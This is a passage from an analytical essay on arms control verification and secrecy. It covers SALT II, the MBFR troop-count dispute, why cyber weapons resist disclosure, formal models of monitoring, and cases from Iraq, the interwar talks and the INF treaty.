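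Providing even this much information was a large step for Moscow. The journalist Strobe Talbott reported that the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, told his American counterpart that he had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

The most awkward remaining question was how to classify the Soviet Backfire bomber, which both sides could see. The Soviet Union said it was not meant for attacks on the United States, but American officials feared that it could reach American territory. The data base did not count it. Instead, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement about the aircraft and confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of those commitments.

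SALT II never came into force, although both governments said they would respect its limits. Like SALT I, it relied on national technical means, or each side's own monitoring. A government may lose such monitoring through a revolution in a third country, or because its rival decides to hide more. The Iranian revolution in early 1979 deprived the United States of two listening posts it had used to follow Soviet missile tests. Ronald Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Soviet violations he alleged included encrypting data from missile tests.

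### Soldiers in Central Europe

In the talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), outsiders could not produce a troop count that both sides accepted. From 1973 to 1989 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, met in Vienna to discuss cutting their troops in West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland. NATO wanted each alliance to cut its ground troops there to about 700,000.

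Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, gives both alliances' figures. In November 1973 NATO estimated that the Warsaw Pact had 925,000 ground troops in the area and said that it had 777,000 itself. The Pact gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000. NATO's revised estimate that December was more than 150,000 higher than the Pact's figure.

How many troops each side would have to remove depended on whose count was used. By the Pact's count, it had to remove 105,000 troops to reach the common ceiling of 700,000, and NATO had to remove 91,000. By NATO's count, the Pact had to remove more than 260,000, almost three times as many as NATO. Eastern delegates said that the two alliances were already roughly equal and proposed that each cut its forces by about 17 percent. They accepted the common ceiling in June 1978, but only if the West accepted their figures.

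Part of the gap may have come from different definitions of a soldier. NATO counted everyone in army uniform, while the Pact counted only people doing jobs that ground forces normally did. A conscript in army uniform who built roads, for example, might be in NATO's count but not the Pact's. A more detailed breakdown from the Pact in 1978 showed that the largest differences were over Soviet and Polish troops. New figures in 1980 left the gap about the same size.

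NATO wanted to go further and compare figures for each division. The Pact refused, saying that the West was using the dispute to extract information about how Pact forces were organised. The Pact had some reason for concern, since a list of divisions and their strengths would help an enemy judge which units were weakest. NATO also could not promise that the extra detail would settle the dispute.

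Western governments were not entirely sure of their own count either. The Press' *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned* (1976), a Reuters report, mentions an independent estimate by the International Institute for Strategic Studies of about 925,000 Pact ground troops, which the Dutch delegate said was too low. An American cable released by the CIA told the US delegation at an allied conference on the data to record a formal reservation if the conference adopted totals much higher than those agreed that June. Satellites could photograph barracks and tanks, but analysts had to estimate how many soldiers each unit had, since a unit might be at full strength or well below it.

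Eastern delegates argued that the two sides could make cuts without agreeing on the data. This was partly true, because observers could have watched a Soviet division leave East Germany without knowing how many other soldiers were there. But the limit that followed would have covered the soldiers who stayed, and NATO would have had no reliable way to count them. Another CIA document describes how the US president authorised a private approach to Moscow to explore postponing agreement on the data in return for cuts that the West could verify. In December 1985 NATO dropped its demand for agreed figures before a first round of cuts and asked instead for 30 inspections a year. The Pact would not accept them, and the talks ended in February 1989 without an agreement.

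The dispute over data was only part of the problem, because neither side had much interest in a deal. Brady writes that the Pact joined the talks in exchange for the wider conference on European security that it wanted, while the Nixon administration used them to resist pressure in Congress to bring American troops home. Bluth, who draws on newer archives, finds that the Eastern side sought to keep its advantages while restraining West Germany's forces. Without the dispute over data, the governments might have found something else to disagree about. But it gave both alliances a respectable reason to keep disagreeing for years, and neither could settle it by observation alone.

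On 30 January 1989, days before the talks closed, the Pact published much fuller figures for its forces across Europe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*, it declared 59,500 tanks and 71,600 pieces of artillery, while NATO had estimated 51,500 and 43,400. Some of the gap may come from differences in what each side counted, as it did for total manpower, where only the Pact's figures included sailors and airmen. Even so, NATO had apparently underestimated some large and fairly visible weapons. American officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* thought the new figures were roughly right and could make the next round of negotiations easier. The resulting 1990 treaty limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, left limits on troops for later, and required data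 exchanges and inspections.

### What outsiders cannot count

Secretive parties can therefore agree to limit things that are large, slow to build and easy to count. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a closed deal is possible when unilateral monitoring is good enough to deter cheating. Battleships, missile silos and submarines under construction met that standard. High ceilings also helped, because they made small errors tolerable. Ten hidden silos would have added less than 1 percent to a Soviet force of 1,618, but ten hidden bombs would have defeated the purpose of a total ban on bombs.

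Mobile missiles are harder to limit in this way. They can move at night and hide under cover, so the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles needed inspections. Warheads are harder still, because the missile hides them. SALT II dealt with this by assigning each missile type a number of warheads based on its tests. This gave a maximum, but could not show how many warheads were actually on the missiles.

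Other weapons are difficult to monitor because the work of making them can look innocent. A chemical plant can make pesticide or nerve agent, and satellite images may not show which. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about nuclear programmes. Plants that produce fissile material are usually large and few, but engineers can turn it into a bomb at many military sites and pass the work off as ordinary explosives testing.

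Cyber weapons meet none of these conditions. Their owners can copy them in seconds, and much of the work of building them looks like ordinary software development or security research. They also lack the visible testing stage that might have made a MIRV ban possible, because a government can test an attack on its own computers without producing any signal a rival could detect. The rival may not see the weapon until someone uses it, and perhaps not even then.

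## The view that offensive capabilities must stay secret

A government that cannot count its rival's cyber weapons from outside has to ask the rival about them. The rival has good reason to refuse, because describing such a weapon in detail is likely to make it useless.

Suppose two states agree to exchange lists of ten software flaws that each could use against the other. The state that hands over its list first loses ten weapons as soon as the other repairs the flaws. The second state still has its own ten and loses little by breaking its promise, in which case only the first has disarmed. Exchanging the lists at the same time does not solve the problem, because either state can list flaws it no longer needs and keep its more useful ones secret.

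In *Resistance Is Not Futile* (2010), Kristine Rogers, an analyst for the US government, argued that a cyber arms treaty on these terms was not worth having because its members would quickly lose any weapons they revealed. The main benefit she saw was intelligence about the other side's tools, but she doubted even that, since a member could make "token revelations" of weapons that no longer worked.

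### When a state gains by showing a secret weapon

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long use the term clandestine capabilities for those that depend on a weakness the enemy has not noticed. Such a capability may be worth nothing once the enemy fixes the weakness. A new tank, they point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), still works after the enemy learns about it. Cyber weapons are one example of a clandestine capability. Another is tracking submarines by their noise, because the enemy can build quieter submarines.

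Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a state in a long peacetime rivalry can gain by revealing some of its secret weapons, though most scholars had assumed that states would nearly always hide them. Green and Long say a state should hide a weapon that it could not replace and that the rival could easily counter, but can reveal one if it has other ways to do the same job and the rival would need years to respond.

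Their earlier essay gives an example of each. According to East German intelligence, in the early 1980s the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Such a weapon would have been extremely valuable in a war and fairly easy to counter, and Washington kept it secret. When a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about it. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their procedures and encryption quickly.

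The value of revealing a capability also depends on timing. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explained that in a major war a state will simply use the weapon. In a crisis, showing it may persuade the rival to back down, but the rival can then fix the weakness it exploits and revive the dispute two years later. The state gains something lasting only if it can lock in the rival's concession. A treaty is one way to do that, so the argument allows for some disclosure during negotiations.

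The main example used to support this view is the American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s these submarines had short-range missiles and had to patrol fairly close to American shores, where the US Navy was good at tracking them. American officials believed the tracking gave them warning of a Soviet attack that they could not easily get another way. They also expected the Soviet Union to build quieter submarines if it learned how exposed its existing ones were, so they kept the tracking secret.

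John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, gave the secret to Moscow. The Soviet Union then built much longer-range missiles and kept its submarines near its own coast, where its other forces could protect them. The United States took years to recover some of its ability to find them. Walker's spying may not explain the whole change. Holmes (2020), reviewing the article in *Article Review 145*, notes that the Soviet navy had long preferred to stay on the defensive, so longer-range missiles might have led it to keep its submarines near home anyway.

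By the 1980s American officials thought the Soviet Union would struggle to build quiet submarines even if it knew why it needed them. Admirals began to talk openly about submarine hunting, including to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American military and industrial strength, so that they would see they could not match it. Long thinks this was fairly effective. The evidence is limited, though, because the Cold War ended within a few years, and the Soviet Union did build some much quieter submarines in the 1980s.

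### Why cyber weapons perish

A cyber weapon falls at the secretive end of Green and Long's scale when its owner has no substitute and the target can fix the flaw with a few lines of code. Even then, the target has some work to do after an ordinary attack. Hall and Rowe write in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that the target has to detect the attack, find the flaw the attacker used, take the attacker's code apart to learn how to recognise it, and then create and install a patch.

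A rival can take a long time to find and patch the flaw that a cyberweapon exploits. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites an average duration of 312 days for attacks that use zero-day flaws. If a state declares the flaw to its rival, the rival only has to patch it. That may still take a while, since a study cited in the same paper found that about 30 percent of publicly released flaws remained unpatched a month later. The patch also protects computers in countries that never joined the treaty, so the state can no longer use the weapon against them either.

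Many attacks also need a foothold, which is access to a particular network that the attacker has gained in advance. To shut down a power station, for example, a state might first steal an engineer's password and hide a program on a maintenance computer. If the state tells its rival about the foothold, the rival can change the password and wipe the computer the same day. Even a vague statement could lead to the foothold's discovery, because an electricity company that hears a foreign government can switch off its power stations will start looking for intruders.

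A state that disclosed its attack tools could lose sources of intelligence as well as the weapons themselves. Rogers pointed out that spies and attackers often use the same tools, because a program that can copy files from a computer may also be able to delete them. A rival might also copy the disclosed techniques, which is why Rogers thought that monitoring a treaty could start an arms race.

Inspections would make the problem worse. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) argues that this access would show inspectors where the networks were vulnerable. Inspectors could learn how to attack the networks, whereas counting reentry vehicles at a missile base reveals little that would help destroy it.

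### Use it now or save it

The owner of a perishable weapon has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev, two researchers at the University of Michigan, built a model of this choice. It has four main ingredients:

- The stakes are what the owner would gain by using the weapon in the current period, such as a year. The owner knows the present stakes and how often high stakes occur, but not when they will next occur.
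- Persistence, P, is the chance that an unused weapon will still work in the next period.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that the weapon will still work in the next period after the owner has used it.
- The discount rate, w, is what a gain in the next period is worth compared with the same gain now. If w is 0.9, it is worth 90 percent as much.

The owner chooses a threshold and uses the weapon whenever the stakes reach it. Call the chance of that happening in any period p, and the average gain when it happens G. The value of the weapon, V, is then:

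V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The first part covers periods when the owner uses the weapon. The owner gains G and may still have a working weapon afterwards. The second part covers periods when the owner waits, gains nothing, and hopes that the weapon survives. Solving for V gives:

V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes are 10 in one period out of ten and 1 in all the others. Let w and P both be 0.9, and let S be 0.2, so that a weapon is unlikely to survive its first use. An owner who waits for high stakes has a p of 0.1 and a G of 10, and the weapon is worth 1 / (0.19 + 0.063), or about 3.95. An owner who uses the weapon in every period has a p of 1 and a G of 1.9, the average of one 10 and nine 1s. The weapon is then worth 1.9 / 0.82, or about 2.32, so the owner does better by waiting.

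Now suppose the owner has to disclose something that helps the rival search for the flaw, such as the name of the product that contains it, and that this cuts P to 0.3:

| Policy | Value before disclosure (P = 0.9) | Value after disclosure (P = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for high stakes | 3.95 | 1.35 |
| Use in every period | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The second row stays the same because an owner who always uses the weapon never depends on it surviving unused. After the disclosure, the owner does better to strike at once, even in a quiet period when there is little to gain. Striking at once becomes the better choice when P falls below about 0.68. A treaty that set a date for full disclosure could have the same effect, because the owner would have a reason to use the weapon before disclosure made it useless.

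Axelrod and Iliev did not apply their model to disclosure, and this version leaves out the possible consequences of attacking, which may include retaliation or encouraging other states to attack. If each use reduced the owner's payoff by 1, a strike in a quiet period would gain nothing. After disclosure, waiting would then be worth 1.22 and constant use 1.10, so the owner would go back to waiting. The danger of a rushed attack is therefore greatest when the owner expects few consequences.

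A real weapon's persistence is also hard to know. Axelrod and Iliev cite data on hundreds of flaws in Chrome and Firefox, of which other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent within three years. Weapons based on those flaws would have had a persistence close to 1. But the data come from 2009–12, and the model implies that when more people hunt for flaws, persistence falls and owners have reason to use their weapons sooner.

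Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, seems to fit the model. It relied on four zero-days, so Axelrod and Iliev think its persistence was low, and its makers had reason to use it quickly. It then escaped detection for 17 months. Stuxnet is weak support for the model, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated its persistence after they knew how its makers had behaved.

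Another of their cases shows how such estimates can go wrong. In 2010, during a dispute with Japan, China halted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for electronics and cars. Axelrod and Iliev thought China had wasted this power on a minor dispute, because other countries responded by investing in their own supplies. But those countries still hadn't ended their dependence on China 15 years later, and when it restricted exports again in 2025, some foreign carmakers had to stop production.

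### Why a weaker state may want more secrecy

North Korea fears that a list of its nuclear sites would become a list of targets, and China defends secrecy for its smaller arsenal. Both positions are examples of a more general argument that disclosing the same facts is riskier for the state with fewer weapons. If a state with 1,000 accurate missiles learns where its rival keeps 20, it may be able to destroy them all, but the rival can do very little with the locations of the 1,000.

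Green and Long's point about substitutes also implies that the weaker side has more to lose from disclosure. If one intelligence service has 50 ways into its rival's networks and the other has two, a treaty that requires each to disclose two would leave the first with 48 and the second with none.

A strong state can also gain by revealing its capabilities. In 1988 the United States unveiled two stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes this as a successful way of competing with Moscow, since such displays can make a rival doubt its own weapons and waste money. A weak state that described its forces honestly would mostly reveal its weakness. Khrushchev had tried to avoid this by encouraging Americans to overestimate his missiles.

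But a weaker state can also suffer from its rival's secrecy. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that cyber operations generally make strong governments somewhat stronger. It considers a case in which one nuclear power secretly hacks another's nuclear command systems, and the victim goes on relying on weapons that might no longer work. The weaker side therefore has reason to want secrecy for itself and openness from its rival. That could justify a deal in which the stronger side discloses more, but the stronger side would want something in return.

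### Hidden weapons cannot deter

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the country. The machine works, but it deters nobody because the Soviet Union has not yet told anyone about it. Green and Long use the film to explain what a state gives up when it hides a weapon. Rivals that don't know about a weapon cannot fear it, and they will not make concessions in a treaty to get rid of it.

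Hidden weapons can also make war more likely. Suppose a state has 20 nuclear missiles and its rival has secretly found a way to stop them from launching. In a crisis, both refuse to back down, the first state because it believes its missiles protect it and the rival because it knows they don't. Each expects the other to give way, and neither can find out otherwise without a fight. Gartzke and Lindsay think this is more dangerous than an attack the victim has discovered. A government that knows its missiles may fail might launch them early, but it might also compromise.

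Secrecy can even make a weapon less useful to its owner. Holmes points out that forces that never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly. Green and Long describe classified war games in which officers had to trust that a secret weapon existed and would work, and one participant called such weapons "magic pixie dust".

Announcing the weapon may not help, because the rival may think it is a bluff, but proving that it works may show the rival how to stop it. A commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center proposes giving up a single weapon, by revealing one cyber tactic to make a threat believable. The owner could pick a flaw that the software's maker was likely to find soon anyway. The rival would learn that the owner had been able to attack it, but would have to guess whether the owner still could.

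### What a state can reveal without the flaw

A state can often describe what a weapon does without explaining how it works. Holmes gives the example of an anti-ship missile, whose owner can say that it hits ships accurately from a certain distance but keep the technical data secret. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while, according to one of the people behind the effort, feeding it false information about the technology. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. This protected the technology, but an arms control negotiator could hardly rely on disclosures mixed with lies.

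States can also disclose their intentions. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) examined American officials' public statements about Soviet missile submarines and concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred that the US Navy planned to hunt them in a war. Officials could reveal this without revealing how the Navy found the submarines. Similarly, a government could say when it would use cyber weapons, and against what, without naming the software flaws they exploit.

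Disclosing how many cyber weapons a state has is safer than disclosing the flaws they exploit, but such counts are less useful for cyber weapons than for missiles. In the example above, if a state disclosed only how many zero-days it held, and this lowered P from 0.9 to 0.8, each weapon would lose about a quarter of its value, falling from 3.95 to 2.99, but the owner would still do better to wait. The rival would not learn much from the total, because one flaw in a widely used operating system could be worth more than 50 flaws in obscure printers. Borghard and Lonergan also ask how a state could count cyber weapons when their owners can regenerate them and some work only against a particular system.

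Governments could therefore limit their targets instead of their weapons. Rogers opposed a cyber arms treaty but thought an international agreement on acceptable targets might be worthwhile. Two states could promise not to attack each other's hospitals, for example, without revealing what weapons they had. Each would still need to determine who was responsible when a hospital's computers failed, and Rogers thought tracing an attack to its source could be extremely difficult.

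## How much openness a deal needs and how much it can survive

The three views differ on how much a government has to know about a rival's weapons before it signs a treaty, and on what the rival loses by disclosing that information. Coe and Vaynman address both questions in their model of the transparency–security trade-off, which gives two limits on openness: the least that will deter cheating and the most that is safe for the state being watched.

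### Two states and a possible weapon

In the model, state B can try to build a new weapon, and state A watches for signs that it is doing so. The two are also bargaining over something they both want, such as territory. Each period, which might be a year, has four steps:

1. A either attacks or offers B a share of whatever is in dispute.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
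3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in the weapon.
4. When the next period starts, A may receive a signal that B invested.

The game ends in conflict if A attacks or B rejects the offer. "Attack" here means any costly response by A, including sanctions or an arms build-up. If B opens up, A can detect cheating more easily but may also learn things that would help it in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that similar results hold when both states can arm and both can monitor.

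In the model, A learns at once if B succeeds in building the weapon, because B will want to reveal it to demand a better offer. This assumption fits missiles better than software flaws, which may stop working once the rival knows about them.

The numbers in this table are assumed for illustration. They do not come from any real rivalry.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a gain next period is worth, compared with the same gain now | 0.9 |
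| λ | Chance that one period's investment produces the weapon | 0.2 |
| k | Cost to B of investing for one period | 0.1 |
| τc | Chance that A detects a failed investment while B is closed | |
| τo | The same chance while B is open | |
| WnB | What conflict is worth to B once it has the weapon | 7 |
| VpB | What B gets if A catches and punishes it | 3 |
| VcB | What B gets if there is no deal and it stays closed | 3 |
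| WoA | What conflict is worth to A while B is open | |
| S | Surplus: what the two save by making a deal | 1.2 |

If the thing in dispute is worth 1 in each period, it is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10, over the whole game. Suppose that without a deal A would attack, and the conflict would leave A with 5.8 and B with 3. The conflict would destroy the remaining 1.2, which is the surplus a deal would save.

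### The least openness that works

Coe and Vaynman show that a closed deal, in which B gives A no help with monitoring, is possible if and only if:

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(WnB − VpB)

The left side is B's expected loss from cheating. The most A can offer B for complying is the surplus, S. B loses S if the weapon works, which happens with probability λ, or if the investment fails and A detects it, which happens with probability τc(1 − λ). The right side is B's expected gain, which is the probability of getting the weapon times how much better off B is with it than being punished, minus the cost of investing.

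With the values in the table, the right side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 4, or 0.62. The left side is 0.216 + 0.864τc. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when τc reaches about 0.47.

If B cheated in every period at that level of detection, it would get its weapon before A caught it about 35 percent of the time. The deal can still hold because B would lose too much in the other 65 percent of cases.

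A needs to watch more closely when the weapon is more valuable or B can build it faster. Detection would have to reach about 0.68 if WnB were 8 instead of 7, or about 0.87 if λ were 0.3 instead of 0.2. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a country with advanced nuclear technology, which needs closer watching than a beginner because a secret bomb programme there would probably succeed sooner.

Secretive parties can agree on limits whenever unilateral monitoring reaches this level, as it did for battleships and missile silos. If A's satellites and spies give it only a 0.2 chance of detection, B will have to be more open or there will be no deal.

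### The most openness that is safe

An open deal has to meet the same condition with τo in place of τc. It also has to meet a second one:

1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1 − λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left side is the sum of what A could get by attacking while B is open and what B could get by sending the inspectors home and starting to build the weapon. The 1 is the value of the current period, which A and B have already divided. If the total is more than 10, no offer can keep both in the deal.

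With the same values, the left side is 4.32 + 0.9WoA, so WoA can be at most about 6.31. A would get 5.8 from conflict if B stayed closed, so B's openness can raise A's payoff from conflict by only about 0.5 before A would rather fight than keep the deal.

Whether this leaves room for a deal depends on how much A learns along the way. Suppose A starts with a 0.2 chance of detection, and each extra 0.1 shifts a fixed amount of the value of a conflict from B to A:

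| Value shifted to A per extra 0.1 of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that is safe for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

In the last row, monitoring good enough to deter B reveals too much to be safe, so no level of openness works. Deals become impossible once the shift reaches about 0.14. The minimum detection needed also rises down the table, because A needs a larger share of any deal as its prospects in a conflict improve. That leaves B with less to gain from complying, while the weapon remains just as attractive.

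Cyber weapons probably belong in the last row, because inspecting a government's networks also shows how to attack them. In the first row, where inspections reveal only whether B is cheating, Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two sides will always make a deal, however much B wants the weapon.

### Disclosure before there is an offer

The model is about monitoring under a deal, since B decides whether to open up after A has made an offer. Applying it to disclosure before talks means extending it. But Coe and Vaynman show that when no deal is available, B stays closed even though A already knows that B is arming, because openness would only bring B a worse offer or an attack.

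Early disclosure could also leave B with a worse deal if the talks succeed. Suppose B hands over a full inventory, and this raises what A could get by fighting from 5.8 to 6.2 out of a total of 10. A will not accept less than it could get by fighting, so the most a deal can leave B falls from 4.2 to 3.8. Unlike inspections, which B can end if the talks fail, disclosing the inventory cannot be reversed.

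This argument does not apply to every fact. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will reveal anything that strengthens its position, with or without a treaty. The facts a rival has to ask for are therefore mostly those that would hurt the state to reveal.

### Iraq and the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq had to make full declarations and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors considered necessary. The Council linked the end of sanctions to Iraq's compliance. Most of the inspectors worked for the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM).

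By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, which Saddam Hussein planned to restart once sanctions ended, but it still kept inspectors out of some buildings. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

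The places inspectors most needed to see were also the ones Saddam relied on for his safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. Nearly all the obstruction happened at sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

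As a third party, UNSCOM might have avoided this problem, but only if it could keep secrets, and Saddam had good reason to doubt that it could.

American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Finding no weapons did not reassure them, because Iraq had been good at hiding things in the past. The model leaves out this kind of mistake because it assumes that A sometimes misses cheating but never sees cheating that isn't there. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would make deals harder without changing their main results, but the false alarm in 2003 contributed to a war.

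Saddam may have had other reasons for refusing. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq objected to open-ended monitoring because it associated the inspectors with continued sanctions. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) argues that Saddam had learned early on that he could delay inspectors for an hour or two with little consequence. It adds that he thought the United States must already know the state of his programmes, so he would have seen little point in proving it. Coe and Vaynman reject the popular explanation that he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, citing research that found no evidence for it and a good deal against it.

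Saddam may also have had nothing to gain by opening his palaces, if the United States meant to remove him whatever the inspectors found. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), published two months before the invasion, argued that inspections had kept Iraq's weapons capacity acceptably low and that the American policy of regime change was behind the crisis. Coe and Vaynman think the two countries would have avoided the war if inspections had not endangered Saddam. That seems too confident, although the danger does explain which sites he kept inspectors out of.

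### Armies and air forces between the wars

When the great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces in the 1920s and early 1930s, France insisted on inspections and Britain refused them. France wanted to be sure that Germany remained weaker, and without inspections it could not tell how fast Germany could catch up through conscription and aircraft production.

Inspections would probably have worked. Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and British and French officials thought the inspections had succeeded, although Germany had lost the war and could not refuse them.

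Britain feared what inspectors would find in its own depots. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French that the promise was worth very little. Openness can therefore harm a state by weakening an ally's confidence in it, an effect that a model with only two states leaves out.

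The United States similarly worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little sign of this in the conference transcripts or in British and American internal discussions. Governments did argue about which weapons were offensive, but each tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

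### "Anytime, anywhere"

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union found a level of openness that both could accept in negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, many of which were on mobile launchers that satellites could not count reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, Washington proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of sites connected with the missiles. Moscow refused because it believed inspectors would use the visits to study other Soviet weapons.

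Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the United States sometimes tried to claim the moral high ground by proposing inspections it would not have considered safe for itself. It could easily make such proposals while it expected Moscow to reject them.

As an agreement became likely, American officials began to worry that Soviet inspectors in American factories might learn about stealth technology and advanced radar. Critics called the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

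The 1987 treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) gave each side narrower access, allowing short-notice visits to listed sites and a permanent watch at the gate of one missile factory. The Soviet factory also made a missile that the treaty allowed, so the Americans used a sensor that could distinguish it from the banned type without revealing its design. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. They accepted that risk, as a government should under the model once cheating is no longer worthwhile.

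Soviet leaders had meanwhile changed their minds about the danger of inspections. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that resistance to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". By April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing checks more intrusive than the United States would accept, although some of this was probably bluff. In the last weeks of the talks, the Americans wanted to keep some of their own sites off the list.

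Coe and Vaynman conclude that the deal became possible because both sides now thought inspections were fairly safe. The documents support that, but they also show that this judgment depended heavily on who made it. Gorbachev, who came to power between the two rounds, saw little danger in showing foreigners what his generals wanted to hide. Akhromeyev feared embarrassment as well as attack, and Saddam similarly feared for himself more than for Iraq. A government that calls openness a security risk may therefore mean a risk to its leaders.

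### Weapons that look like civilian technology

The model does not predict which weapons will be hardest to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, try to do so using two features of a technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military and civilian versions apart. When they look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. An inspector who visits a plant with many military and civilian uses is likely to learn about much more than the weapon the treaty covers.

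Vaynman and Volpe divided the weapons technologies of the modern era into 29 cases, some of which cover one technology in different periods. These examples show what they found:

| | Military version easy to tell apart | Military version hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties | Nuclear fuel plants: treaties with intrusive inspections |
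| **Many uses** | Warships and tanks: treaties with no inspections or restricted ones | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since 1970: almost no treaties |

Only someone inside an enrichment plant can tell whether it is enriching uranium for a power station or a bomb. But an inspector there learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so a state may accept the inspection. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but did not mention wider military risks. They also saw a benefit, because inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

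Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table the "dead zone". The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans denied it was a weapon but could not find a way to let Moscow check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to verify a ban could reveal information that would create "an unacceptable risk".

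The Biological Weapons Convention is the only treaty in the dead zone. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme despite the treaty. Governments can sign a treaty they cannot check, but it may not restrain them.

States can also limit the damage from inspections by setting an end date. The INF treaty's inspections stopped after 13 years, and each side then went back to relying on its own intelligence. By then the banned missiles had been eliminated years earlier, so there was less to check.

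Some of the classifications are debatable. Vaynman and Volpe put aircraft among the weapons that are easy to tell from civilian versions. That seems fair for a modern fighter, but in 1921 British officials saw only a "narrow line" between commercial and military aviation. Only two of the 29 cases fall in the most favourable group and five in the dead zone, so moving one or two would make a noticeable difference.

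Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded where the missile freeze of 1964 had failed because satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe give a different reason, that Soviet missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles with the same rockets from the same pads, so even a good photograph could not show which was which. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and more specialised. Better satellites and this clearer separation probably both helped, but the record does not show which mattered more.

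Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to end up in the dead zone too. Military and civilian systems would differ mainly in their code, and a state that let a rival read the code might reveal secrets about many other products and weapons. They suggest that states limit how they use such technologies instead of what they own. Rivals would then discover a violation only after it had done some damage.

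### What else could explain the failures

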